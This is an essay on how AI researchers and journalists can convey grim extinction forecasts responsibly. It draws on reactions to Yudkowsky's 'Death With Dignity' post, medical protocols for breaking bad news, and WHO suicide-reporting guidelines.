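Yudkowsky wrote of doubling the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". He must have meant a number that rounds to zero, because doubling an actual zero leaves it at zero. He predicted that a handful of projects would contribute a few bits between them, well short of ten, and that more bad news and then extinction would follow.

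Much of the post is about how to behave when the odds are that bad. Yudkowsky told readers not to pretend that a favourite scheme would work, not to lie to keep others calm, and not to abandon their ethics for a plan that would almost certainly fail. He advised anyone who needed to break down to do it in private or with a trusted friend. He wrote that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, and it hadn't helped.

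### The confusion over the date

The last questioner in the post asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" and then advises the questioner to decide what to believe by working out what is true.

Many readers couldn't tell what Yudkowsky meant. A colleague at MIRI, who checked the explanation with him and Nate Soares, wrote in the comments that only the title and the last answer were jokes, that MIRI had not given up, and that its staff didn't have to share Yudkowsky's outlook. In a survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had estimated the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five therefore gave humanity a chance of about 30% or better, but a reader who took "MIRI announces" at face value would have thought they all shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty of failure.

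Yudkowsky wrote in the post that he wanted to offer an "easy line of retreat" to people who might panic. The intention was kind, but it is hard to reconcile with his own rule against comforting lies. The offer may also have failed to help those people, since a frightened reader had no way of knowing whether he was joking when he predicted doom or when he denied it.

### How readers took it

One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears. Another decided to start working on alignment because it was now clear that the experts had no solution. In a popular reply, a third rejected the whole attitude with an obscenity and expected to fight harder for a future worth having than for dignity. Someone else proposed keeping the log-odds and replacing "dignity" with "heroism".

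A few readers responded with desperate schemes. One suggested wiring an electrode to a researcher's pleasure centres and letting a colleague control it. Another could imagine a third world war being "a great thing" if each side destroyed the other's data centres. Yudkowsky told some of the people who wanted long shots that everyone would almost certainly still die even if their plans worked.

The post also prompted similar writing. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list of resources last updated in 2023, notes that many people in the community went on to publish their own emotional strategies for facing doom. The commenters chose to write, so their comments can't show how a typical reader felt, but they do show that the post motivated some people to work and made others cry.

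### "Play to your outs"

The best-known reply came within days from Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games such as Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. Good players who are far behind work out which cards could save them, instead of trying to limit their losses. They then play as though one of those cards will come, while knowing it probably won't.

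Ladish was willing to assume that Yudkowsky was right about the odds, and he kept the goal of raising the log-odds, but he objected to the slogan. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. He had also just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation because Yudkowsky constantly said that every plan would fail. Ladish didn't know how common this was.

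Commenters objected that card players can count their outs, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs. Someone who wrongly believes there is only one way left to survive may do something terrible to bring it about. Causing huge damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a few such people could do more harm than many people inspired by the slogan could do good. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and that the bigger problem was how few people were trying to find good plans. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's version, arguing that when every plan seems to have a 0% chance of working, people can't rank plans by probability but may still sense which is more dignified.

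Ladish and Yudkowsky could disagree about all this while assuming the same forecast and pursuing the same goal, so a speaker can change how hopeless a message sounds without changing the forecast. An expert who knows that one honest wording demoralises fewer people than another has a good reason to use it.

### Researchers who don't save for retirement

Experts can also convey hopelessness by describing how they live. In August 2025 Soares told the Atlantic that he wasn't saving for retirement. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, reported that people like Soares were moving towards "a sort of fatalism", and that Soares believed it was too late for adequate technical safeguards.

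Soares repeated the point on a podcast in October 2026. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares still has the retirement account he opened at Google but hasn't paid into it for about ten years. The host asked whether he thought humanity would more likely than not be gone within a decade, and he said yes. He also said, "I don't think it's inevitable," and added that he does everything he can to prevent it. He recalled C. S. Lewis's hope that the atomic bomb would find people playing tennis rather than cowering, and said he would like it to find them lobbying for nonproliferation treaties.

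Soares had said "more than 50%", but a day later the headline of *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) described him as "so sure we're all going to die", and the summary referred to the "certainty" of an AI apocalypse.

Such remarks make headlines because they seem to prove that the speaker means it. Soares will be poorer if he is wrong, which is decent evidence of his sincerity but very weak evidence about the size of the risk. Pujol (2026), in *Je n'épargne pas pour ma retraite*, points out that Elon Musk also told people in January not to worry about retirement, but for the opposite reason: he expects AI to bring abundance.

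### Sincerity and grief

People who expect everyone they love to die have reason to grieve, and it would be cruel to demand that they hide it because they are experts. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2025) compares the feeling to living with a terminally ill relative, except that the diagnosis covers everybody. Ruby was a new parent and doubted that the child would reach adolescence. Ruby's wife wrote to their daughter that they might not be able to give her a good world, but hoped to give her a good childhood.

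Openness like this can help other people. *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) describes a doctoral student who felt "lonely and a bit crazy" because everyone in his lab thought the danger was science fiction. When Tobes published the memoir, a reader replied that it helped to know others felt the same. Forced cheerfulness would also mislead people, as the doctor did when he walked in smiling to deliver bad test results.

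Yudkowsky is more critical of emotional display than his reputation suggests. Journalists sometimes ask how he is coping with the end of the world. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, a December 2025 post, he gives his usual answer that he dislikes drama and remembers that "it's not about me". He thinks President Truman was right to be angry when Robert Oppenheimer expressed remorse to him over the atomic bomb, because Oppenheimer was turning a conversation about nuclear weapons into one about his own guilt. A commenter replied that "pathos works" and that people listen to characters who show emotion.

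Both have a point. Emotion attracts attention, but the attention may go to the speaker, as Soares found when a long interview about superintelligence became a story about his pension. Restraint also has limits. Yudkowsky himself kept his feelings mostly out of "Death With Dignity", but the forecast still made someone cry.

Sincerity is enough to justify an expert in saying "I'm grieving", but "there's no point in trying" is a claim about the world and needs evidence like any other. Ruby, who keeps the two separate, expects doom and puts the chance of getting lucky at perhaps 3% or 5%, but concludes that a good person keeps working because nobody knows enough to rule out a surprise.

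### Reading an expert's mood as evidence

Airline passengers sensibly watch the cabin crew's faces in bad turbulence, because the crew know what normal turbulence feels like. Listeners may likewise take an AI researcher's despair as a sign of danger, especially if they suspect the researcher has seen things a company won't publish.

But moods have many causes. Ruby warns that depression makes every prediction gloomier, and admits being tempted to become as pessimistic as possible so that further bad news would hurt less. Tobes woke most mornings in February 2023 with a sense of doom, and could list possible reasons besides AI, including the winter darkness, an anxious temperament and uncertain funding. A stranger who heard only that someone in AI safety felt doomed could not take these other reasons into account.

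When many people absorb such moods, the result can be what the philosopher Émile Torres calls an "existential mood". *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) describes this as a public mood that rests on assumed answers to questions such as whether human extinction is likely, near or inevitable. The essay's title shows how far one remark can spread. Around 2017, Torres asked a senior political scientist how he was doing, and he replied, "every day feels like a funeral". The reply contained no probability or argument, but it has haunted Torres ever since.

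Experts can make their moods less misleading by explaining them. If an expert says, "I'm gloomier than last year because the new models hide their reasoning," listeners can check that claim. An expert who is gloomier because of exhaustion can say so, and listeners will know not to change their estimates. Yudkowsky did some of this in 2022, when he mentioned that he had partly burned himself out.

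### Imitation within a small community

At a London party in the summer of 2022, a cheerful alignment researcher told Tobes that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. He wasn't giving advice, but over the next few weeks Tobes wondered whether to pay in less too, and he was still thinking about it a year later.

The researcher's colleagues may each have reached that decision independently, or a few may have copied the rest. Either way, "no one in my org" would impress an outsider equally. Counting copied decisions separately is the same mistake that distorts averages of p(doom), but it is harder to correct here because nobody publishes an independent impression of despair. Tobes later ran an event where guests put notes on a wall chart as they arrived, showing when they expected human-level AI and how likely they thought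 a catastrophe was. Late arrivals could see the earlier notes. The second-largest cluster, at around a 75% chance of everyone being killed in about seven years, gave Tobes "a pang of fear".

Disclaimers help only a little. Under a copy of *No one in my org puts money in their pension* on another forum, a commenter regretted every contribution they had made to their pension, mainly because of Gemini 1.5, a Google model from early 2024. They asked readers not to treat this as financial advice. The commenter was honest in separating their own view from a recommendation, but readers still learned that a confident peer no longer expected to reach old age.

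Groups can also talk their members out of despair. When Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong users in November, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, the first two replies argued against stopping. But calm can spread as easily as despair and be just as wrong. In January 2020, Tobes felt reassured when an accomplished government economist dismissed the new virus in China as media hype.

Well-known figures have the most influence, so they have the most reason, when they say they have given something up, to add what they are still working on. Yudkowsky adds that people partly act out the reactions they expect of themselves. If a community's leaders treat collapse as the natural response to bad odds, some members who wouldn't otherwise have collapsed will do so.

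### Forum, podcast and television

Many of the people who read "Death With Dignity" on LessWrong knew what log-odds were, and they could question Yudkowsky, its author. His colleague corrected misreadings in the comments, and he argued with readers who had drawn reckless conclusions. *For Every Ailment* is a speech for a community's winter gathering by Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager and a former therapist. She admitted how hard it is to look at the possible end of humanity "without crumpling" and shared what she had learned about coping with dread, which many in the audience already felt.

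Broadcasting gives frightened listeners little chance to question an expert. In the public radio report *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Kaste asked Soares whether everything around the listener would really be gone in a few years. Soares said it might take a couple of years or a dozen, and Kaste moved on to critics who call the fear overblown. Listeners heard that experts disagree, but they couldn't ask Soares anything themselves.

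The risk of violence also grows when people have no way to respond to what they hear. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad movement to turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. Despair increases the risk more than alarm alone, because it implies that political action has already failed.

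Speakers can't rely on a small audience, however. Lambert (2026) writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that warnings about AI used to stay inside one community and fade, but that by September the wider public had become more receptive to them. A forum post can now reach television within a day, without the comments that explained it, so an April Fool's joke about extinction would be a much worse idea today than it was in 2022.

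An expert may still express grief to a mass audience, but needs to state the despair and its limits in the same sentence, because editors cut between sentences. Soares gave his forecast in one answer and said "I don't think it's inevitable" in another, which made the second easy to drop. A single sentence such as "We'll probably be dead within ten years, and I spend every day trying to prevent it" would have been harder to cut.

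## What medicine's rules for breaking bad news can teach

Doctors have much more practice than AI researchers at telling people they may die. In *SPIKES* (2000), Baile, Buckman and colleagues report that about three-quarters of those surveyed at a 1998 conference of American cancer specialists broke bad news to patients at least five times a month. Yet until a few decades ago, most doctors preferred to hide a cancer diagnosis because they thought the news would do more harm than good. Some people want to keep grim AI forecasts from the public for the same reason.

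### How doctors stopped hiding cancer

In 1672 the French physician Samuel de Sorbière considered telling patients the truth, but he thought it might seriously damage medical practice and wouldn't catch on, according to *Talking to patients about cancer*, an editorial in the *BMJ*. It didn't catch on for almost three centuries. *Telling the patient* (1995) describes a British ward round in 1960, when the cardiologist Paul Wood asked a student whether he would like to have an enlarged heart. When the student said no, Wood told him not to say it in front of the patient.

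The next year, a researcher named Oken published a survey of doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago, which found that 90% preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Even those who told patients often avoided the word. Most of the doctors said they had learned their approach from experience, but CancerNetwork reports that their other answers suggested they had made up their minds beforehand, for emotional and personal reasons. Experience couldn't have taught them much anyway, since doctors who never tell patients the truth don't see how patients cope with it.

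In 1977 Novack and colleagues gave Oken's questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979) reports that 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell the patient. The low response rate doesn't explain the reversal. Even if everyone who didn't reply favoured concealment, 37% of the staff would have favoured telling, compared with about 10% of Oken's doctors. Both groups said clinical experience was the main reason for their policy, though their policies were opposite. An AI executive who says he knows from experience that the public would panic may also be mistaken.

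Better treatments had made a cancer diagnosis less hopeless, and patients wanted the truth. In a survey of 1,251 Americans published in 1982, 96% said they would want to know if they had cancer, and 85% would want a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if the outlook was grave. Doctors were slower to give those estimates than to tell patients they had cancer. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* (Fortunato, Scharf and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which doctors said they would give a frank estimate only 37% of the time, even when patients asked for one.

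### Therapeutic privilege

Doctors once claimed a right, which became known as therapeutic privilege, to withhold information they thought would harm the patient. The American Medical Association's 1847 code of ethics gave doctors a "sacred duty" to avoid anything that might discourage a patient. Much later, the association's rule on informed consent still allowed doctors not to mention a risk if hearing about it would pose an immediate and serious psychological threat to the patient.

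The AMA removed that exception in 2006, and its *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022) includes the report that explains why. Many patients want detailed information even when it is bad, and they need it to make decisions about treatment and the rest of their lives. Patients who discover that a doctor has hidden something may stop trusting doctors in general. The report acknowledges that little was known about how much alarming news harms patients, so it does not claim that the truth is harmless.

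Doctors may still delay bad news in some cases, but they need a definite plan to disclose it later. They should also respect a patient's genuine wish not to know. Some ethicists would allow a little more. Braddock, in Relias Media's *Should MDs ration what they say to patients?*, says withholding information can still be justified in rare cases, though the acceptable limits have narrowed.

The report rules out two reasons for delay that are also common in arguments about AI. A doctor may not delay bad news just to give the patient hope, and a researcher who talks about cures to avoid sharing a grim forecast is doing much the same thing, even without lying. A doctor also may not delay bad news to keep the patient from refusing treatment. An AI company that plays down the danger because voters might demand a shutdown is also trying to prevent a refusal, and it has less excuse, because the doctor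 believes the patient needs the treatment.

People who soften bad news may also be protecting themselves. Psychologists have found that people are reluctant to pass on bad news because it makes them anxious, they feel responsible for it, and they fear the listener will think badly of them. This reluctance, called the MUM effect, is stronger when the listener already seems distressed. It could explain some of the mild language that Jacob Coxon heard executives use with the press, even if they had no plan to deceive.

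### The six steps of SPIKES

Doctors need to break bad news sensitively as well as honestly. Baile and colleagues warn that telling patients the truth insensitively can upset them as much as lying to them. Their protocol, SPIKES, is named after its six steps: setting, perception, invitation, knowledge, emotions, and strategy and summary.

Suppose Priya, an alignment researcher, puts the risk of extinction within ten years at 10%. At a family dinner, her brother-in-law Tom, who has been reading the news, asks her, "Are we going to die?"

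A doctor would start by finding somewhere private, sitting down and silencing their pager. Priya could suggest a walk after dinner, especially if there are children at the table. Doctors also rehearse difficult conversations, and Priya has good reason to, because other people will ask her the same question.

Next she should find out how Tom sees the situation. The rule for doctors is "before you tell, ask", because they can't judge how upsetting the news will be until they know what the patient expects. If Tom thinks scientists have proved that everyone will die by 2030, Priya's honest answer will be a relief. If he has only heard that AI might take his job, the same answer will be a shock. The Center for AI Safety advises speakers to begin with shared values, such as wanting new technology to work as intended. That is friendly, but it doesn't tell Priya what Tom already believes.

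The third step is to get an invitation, which means asking how much the person wants to know. Tom's question sounds like an invitation, but he may be asking for comfort. Priya could say, "Do you want my honest odds, or would you rather hear what people are doing about it?" Baile and colleagues consider avoiding information a legitimate way to cope, so if Tom doesn't want the odds, Priya should drop the subject and offer to answer questions later.

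If he does want them, she should warn him that the news isn't good, then give it in plain words and small pieces. She might say, "I'm afraid I can't tell you there's nothing to worry about. I think we'll probably be fine, but I'd say there's a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years. That's my own judgement, and plenty of people in my field would give a lower number." Then she should stop and check what he has understood. Doctors learn to avoid saying "There is nothing more we can do for you", because patients usually have other goals that medicine can help with, such as controlling pain. An AI researcher who says "We're finished" makes a similar mistake, and in Priya's case the statement would also contradict her own estimate.

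Tom may go quiet or get angry. At the 1998 conference, 52% of doctors expected that responding to emotions would be the hardest step. People find it hard to discuss anything else until the feeling has eased, though researchers may be tempted to answer fear with more arguments. Priya could say, "I can see this has frightened you. It frightens me too." A doctor may tell a patient, "I also wish the news were better." Both express their own feelings to support the listener, without making the conversation about themselves.

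The last step is to agree on a plan, once the person is ready to discuss one. Patients with a clear plan tend to be less anxious. Priya could name a bill that Tom might support and tell him to keep paying into his pension. Patients often overestimate what a treatment can do, so she should also make sure he doesn't expect too much from one bill. Forlini criticised Coxon for leaving out this step. Coxon also skipped the second and third steps, but nobody can ask millions of strangers what they want to know before posting on X.

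The evidence for SPIKES is weaker than its fame might suggest. Workshops made doctors more confident about breaking bad news, but Baile and colleagues acknowledged that the protocol did not come entirely from data and that they did not yet know whether patients would find it helpful.

### Whether an honest prognosis destroys hope

At the same conference, 58% of doctors said the hardest part of discussing bad news was being honest without taking away hope. Mack and colleagues tested whether honesty takes away hope by surveying 194 parents of children being treated for cancer in Boston. *Communication About Prognosis Between Parents and Physicians of Children With Cancer* reports that many parents were upset by the prognosis, but those parents were no less likely to want to be told it.

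In their 2007 paper on the same parents, nearly half said that the way the oncologist communicated always made them feel hopeful. Parents who remembered hearing more about the prognosis were more likely to say this, even when the child had less than a 25% chance of being cured. After adjusting for other factors, each extra piece of information multiplied the odds by 1.6. A parent's chance of always feeling hopeful would rise from 40%, for example, to about 52%. High-quality communication multiplied the odds by 6.6, about as much as four extra pieces of information.

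The survey can't prove that honesty caused the hope. Warm doctors may both explain more and leave parents more hopeful, and hopeful parents may remember their doctors as more open. The palliative care blog Pallimed (2007) said it would have been better to record the conversations and measure hope afterwards. It also noted that the researchers themselves used hopeful language when they described a 25% to 49% chance of survival as "somewhat likely".

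Later studies mostly agree. Fortunato and colleagues cite a study of 672 patients with advanced cancer whose hope had increased three months after they discussed the end of life. They also describe brain tumour patients who felt their doctors had taken hope away. Some of those doctors had told patients outright that there was no hope.

The largest set of evidence comes from *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* (van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues, 2020), a review of 18 studies. In two experiments, volunteers who watched a filmed consultation showed physical signs of stress when the doctor said the disease was incurable. Most studies of longer-term well-being found that patients who heard their prognosis were either no worse off or better off. In one of the filmed experiments, viewers were less anxious if the doctor also promised not to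 abandon the patient.

There were exceptions. In one study, men who thought they had little time left were more anxious if their oncologists reported discussing life expectancy fully. In an experiment, explicit survival figures made people who habitually seek out detailed information more anxious and uncertain than other people. Similarly, the people who read the most about AI forecasts may be the ones most upset by them.

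This evidence weakens the argument that honest forecasts will destroy the public's hope. But the patients had doctors who could answer questions and look after them, and most people who read a grim AI forecast have nobody like that.

### Telling dying children

As a young nurse in the early 1990s, Ulrika Kreicbergs watched hospital staff and the families of three dying boys avoid talking about the boys' deaths, according to CBS News. She later helped survey parents in Sweden who had lost a child to cancer between 1992 and 1997. *Talking about death with children who have severe malignant disease* (Kreicbergs, Valdimarsdottir and colleagues, 2004) reports that 449 of the 561 eligible parents responded.

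None of the 147 parents who had talked with their child about death regretted it. Of the 258 who had not, 69 (27%) wished they had. Parents who had sensed that their child knew death was near were much more likely to regret not talking (47%) than those who had not sensed this (13%).

None of the 147 parents who talked regretted it, but a small share of parents could still regret talking. If 2% of such parents did, a group of 147 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The parents also decided for themselves whether to talk, and those who did may have had children who wanted to. If the other parents had talked because a rule required it, some might have regretted it. Of the parents who kept silent, 73% didn't regret that either.

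The survey took place four to nine years after the deaths, when it might have been painful for parents to admit that their last conversations with their children had done harm. It also measured the parents' regret, and nobody could ask the children. Ebell, who appraised the study for family doctors, rated its evidence level 4, near the bottom of the usual five-level scale.

Parents' views about being told themselves are clearer than their views about telling children. *Communication about diagnosis and prognosis* (Bartholdson, Kreicbergs and colleagues, 2022) reports a newer Swedish survey of 232 bereaved parents, 93% of whom thought doctors should tell parents when there is no more hope of a cure. But 56% said that nobody had told their child, and the parents weren't asked whether they had wanted the child to be told. These findings don't show what parents should tell a healthy child about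 AI, because a dying child can often already feel that something is badly wrong.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Most of these studies involved patients who were dying of their illness or had a high chance of dying from it, which is very different from facing a 10% chance of extinction. In a comment on *You will be OK*, someone who had worked with hospice patients wrote that those most at peace had accepted the inevitable. Boaz Barak replied that the hospice analogy was "very off the mark", because he expects AI to do much more good than harm. Even if he is wrong about that, acceptance suits a dying patient better than a citizen who could still help prevent extinction.

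Doctors can also ask each patient what they want to know, and patients differ. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) found that Korean Americans and Mexican Americans were more likely than other groups to want their families to handle medical information and decisions. It recommended that doctors ask patients whether they prefer this. A broadcaster has to choose one message for everyone. In the 1982 survey, 15% of people didn't want a realistic estimate of a grave outlook. If the same were true of an audience of ten million, 1.5 million people would hear one against their wishes.

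A doctor's estimate also usually has better evidence behind it than an AI forecast. Patients with glioblastoma, an incurable brain cancer, typically live 15 to 20 months with standard treatment, and doctors know this from following earlier patients. Even so, Fortunato and colleagues recommend telling patients at the first visit that the cancer is incurable and will probably affect their thinking, but leaving life expectancy until later, when the genetic test results have arrived and the patient has had time to get over the shock.

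An AI researcher could do something similar by starting with the facts she is surest of, such as that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, and explaining her estimate of the odds afterwards. But no upcoming test result will settle those odds, so if she waits until she is sure, she will never give them. The AMA insists on a definite plan to prevent this kind of indefinite delay.

A warning about AI can change the danger, whereas a tumour grows at the same rate however many people know about it. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing on AI's dangers for other senators within days of Coxon's post. This strengthens the case for telling the public, because voters can help to prevent the outcome, but it also tempts speakers to choose the forecast with the best political effect. Doctors face a similar temptation. Fortunato and colleagues describe a study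 of filmed consultations in which doctors most often raised the possibility of death when they were recommending a treatment. The doctors used these warnings, which may have been true, to overcome patients' resistance.

The comparison with medicine is weakest when the person giving the news works for a frontier lab, because Anthropic builds the technology it warns about, whereas an oncologist didn't cause the patient's cancer. Lab employees still owe the public no less honesty than doctors owe their patients. The AMA requires doctors to disclose their own errors, and a lab employee who knows that the company's systems have attacked someone is in much the same position as a doctor who has made an error.

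### The rules that still apply

In a private conversation like Priya's, all six steps of SPIKES work with little change. Someone addressing a mass audience has to skip the invitation, but can warn people what is coming so that they can stop reading or leave the room. The warning is a poor substitute on social media, where people often share the worst sentence without it.

A good interviewer can do some of the asking. A radio host can find out what listeners have been writing in about, ask the researcher to explain jargon, and check whether "a 10% chance" means a 90% chance of survival. Hinton's BBC interviewer could have asked him about the other 90%.

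Some of medicine's rules apply to an audience of any size because they don't depend on knowing the listener. Speakers can use plain words, give the odds of survival along with the odds of death, and avoid saying that nothing can be done. They shouldn't hide the danger to keep people hopeful or to stop them from objecting.

The rules on trust matter more for AI than for medicine, because a listener can't check the forecast against past cases. Under the AMA's *Code of Medical Ethics*, patients have a right to a second opinion and a right to know about their doctor's conflicts of interest. A researcher at an AI lab can respect both rights for her listeners in a couple of sentences, by naming a well-informed critic who thinks she is wrong and saying that she owns shares in the company.

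## Protecting vulnerable readers and viewers

Some people who read a grim AI forecast are already depressed, very anxious or thinking about suicide. A researcher who posts on X can't tell who they are. Journalists who cover suicides have faced this problem for decades, and many now follow safe messaging guidelines, which are meant to keep a story from harming vulnerable readers.

### Why suicide reporting has rules

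Some coverage of suicide is followed by more suicides. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel, who takes his own life. In the 1970s, a researcher named Phillips studied 33 months in which the American press ran a front-page story about a suicide, and found that suicides rose significantly in 26 of them. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes his study and more than 100 later ones in *Preventing suicide* (2023), its current guide for journalists.

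Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled the 20 studies they considered reliable enough:

| Coverage | Change afterwards | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | 13% more suicides | 14 |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method | 30% more suicides by that method | 11 |
| One more article about suicide in general | No clear change (0.2%) | 5 |

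The celebrity studies typically covered the four weeks after the news. In a country with 1,000 suicides a month, a 13% rise would mean 130 more deaths. The true increase may be smaller, because Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs that studies with weaker results were less likely to be published.

Some stories may have the opposite effect. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, examined 497 articles from Austria's 11 largest newspapers. For each article, they looked at the areas where the newspaper sold well and compared the suicide rate in the week after publication with the rate two weeks earlier. After articles about people who had considered suicide but found another way to cope, the weekly rate fell by an average of 0.08 per 100,000 people. After articles focused on research and statistics, it rose by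 0.14. They named the protective effect after Papageno, a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to take his own life until three boys remind him of alternatives.

This study is weak evidence by itself. The correlation between coping stories and suicide rates was −0.11, so the stories accounted for only about 1% of the variation, and the design couldn't show cause. Some results also didn't fit the guidelines. Suicides rose slightly after articles that gave a support service's contact details (a correlation of 0.10) or quoted experts (0.13). Newspapers often put such information in otherwise sensational stories, which may explain the link. Editors may also be more likely to print a helpline number when suicides are already rising.

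Experiments have since given the Papageno effect firmer support. WHO counts eight randomised trials that found benefits from material about coping and prevention. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled the trials of such stories and found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people.

### What WHO asks of journalists

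WHO's main advice is to:

- give details of a few good support services, ideally at the start of the story
- tell stories of people who got through a crisis
- keep suicides off the front page and avoid repeating the story
- leave out the method and the place
- never present suicide as normal or as a solution to problems
- never reduce a suicide to a single cause
- keep sensational language, and usually the word "suicide", out of headlines

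Anyone in crisis in the United States can call or text 988 at any hour, and people in the UK and Ireland can call the Samaritans on 116 123.

After Vienna introduced guidelines for reporting on subway suicides, those suicides fell by 75% and the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. WHO credits the guidelines, though other things may have changed at the same time. Guidelines work only if journalists follow them, and *Co-Creating Safe Suicide Reporting Guidelines with Journalists* (Geegan and Rhein, 2026) describes compliance as uneven.

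Nobody appears to have written comparable rules for stories about AI catastrophe. The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) reported in May that journalism organisations had not issued consistent standards for covering AI. The broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported that a university research centre in Hong Kong extended its suicide-reporting recommendations to social media users and platforms on 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon's thread. Those recommendations would not cover a viral post about human extinction.

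### What one frightened reader asked for

In 2023 a content writer who was worried that ChatGPT would take her job began reading about AI. She soon came across Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and began to worry that AI might kill her. She looked for a less bleak view but found Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic than Hinton. She then asked for help on an online forum whose members discuss AI risk.

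She described herself as prone to existential anxiety, and said she now spent every free moment looking up other people's timelines and p(doom) estimates, which was like getting diagnoses from about thirty doctors. Her friends and family thought the subject was ridiculous. She didn't see how someone with her school maths could help, and she was struggling to save money, look after her mental health or look for a job she liked.

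She asked how worried other people were, how they coped, and how the danger affected their daily lives, but she didn't ask anyone to stop publishing forecasts. She had spent a month looking for a sentence that began "most experts believe", and an accurate account of what researchers think gave her some protection. The AI Impacts survey reassured her slightly because its typical answer of 5% was far below the estimates of the best-known pessimists.

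One person with a master's degree in machine learning replied that she could already contribute by writing about what she learned for other confused people. Other members argued about whether AI is as likely as a supervolcano to kill everyone, and about what kind of probability each estimate was.

One appeal can't show what most frightened readers want, but others have since described similar problems. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complains that media coverage of the debate leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers". Coleman (2026) writes in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that more people are taking their worries about AI to therapists.

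### Rules that might carry over

Guidelines for reporting on suicide, such as WHO's, work partly by giving vulnerable readers less to imitate. An extinction forecast doesn't describe anything a reader could imitate, so if one contributes to a suicide, it probably does so by making the reader feel hopeless. There seems to be no study of whether this happens, so applying any of WHO's rules to AI forecasts is an extrapolation.

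Researchers could compare the number of suicides before and after 8 September, as they do for celebrity deaths, but they would miss a small effect. The United States has roughly 4,000 suicides a month, and that number often varies by 60 or more by chance. A 13% rise, or 520 more deaths, would stand out, but a 1% rise, or 40 more, would be indistinguishable from chance.

Some of the rules are worth borrowing even without this evidence, because an honest speaker gives up little by following them. One is to avoid claiming that death is certain. Suicidal people often think in all-or-nothing terms, and *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* found that suicides rose slightly after articles that used words like "proven" and "undeniable" more than words like "maybe". The correlation was only 0.13, and it weakened after adjustment for other features of the articles. Applying a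 finding about suicide stories to AI forecasts is also a big stretch. But someone who puts the risk at 10% has no reason to sound certain, and Davila Montenegro asks journalists to keep the "could" in Coxon's warning for accuracy alone.

The rule against presenting suicide as a solution needs the least adapting to AI forecasts, because it is still about suicide. Speakers shouldn't joke that an early death would be the sensible way out, and reporters shouldn't quote such jokes. By this standard, "death with dignity" was a bad slogan because it brings assisted dying to mind.

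WHO also advises against attributing a suicide to a single cause. If someone who feared AI died by suicide, campaigners and AI labs might blame each other. A headline blaming either would be too simple, and readers with the same fear might identify with the person who died.

Telling stories of people who coped extrapolates further from the evidence, because the trials tested stories about suicidal crises and fear of AI may respond differently. A useful story might describe a nurse who slept badly for months after reading the forecasts, but now sleeps well and occasionally writes to her senator. It wouldn't have to claim that the forecasts were wrong. WHO advises against making such people seem heroic, because readers in crisis may feel that they could never do the same. A profile of someone who retrained as an alignment researcher would have this fault for the content writer, who had already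 ruled out becoming one.

A crisis line's number is easy to add to an article and can help a reader who is thinking about suicide, but the line's staff can't tell her whether AI will kill everyone. Printing the number under every article about AI might imply that suicidal despair is a normal response to the news, though this worry is speculative too. An editor could include it with articles that dwell on despair. Other articles could give readers what the content writer was looking for, a fair summary of expert opinion and something an ordinary person can do.

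### Why some rules cannot apply

A reporter covering a suicide can usually leave out the method without depriving readers of anything they need. But a report on Evan Hubinger's AI forecast needs both his 10% figure and his ten-year timeframe, because they are the news. WHO's advice to keep suicide off the front page and out of headlines doesn't suit such forecasts either, because voters can't respond to a danger they never hear about.

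The advice against repetition partly applies to AI forecasts. New evidence or a proposed law justifies another story, but an editor needn't rerun the most frightening quotation every day. Writers can also leave out vivid descriptions of how people would die. Judging by the experiments on fear appeals, such descriptions probably wouldn't make a warning more persuasive.

### Content warnings

An editor could leave the forecast unchanged and put a content warning above it, but the evidence for such warnings is poor. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2022) combined the results of 12 reports. The published version (2023) concludes that warnings made people more anxious before they saw upsetting material and had no effect on how they felt about it afterwards.

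Warnings didn't reliably help people avoid the material. In some circumstances they made people more likely to look at it, possibly because of a "forbidden fruit" effect, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Life in Mind's summary of the meta-analysis notes that the researchers advise against using warnings as a mental health tool.

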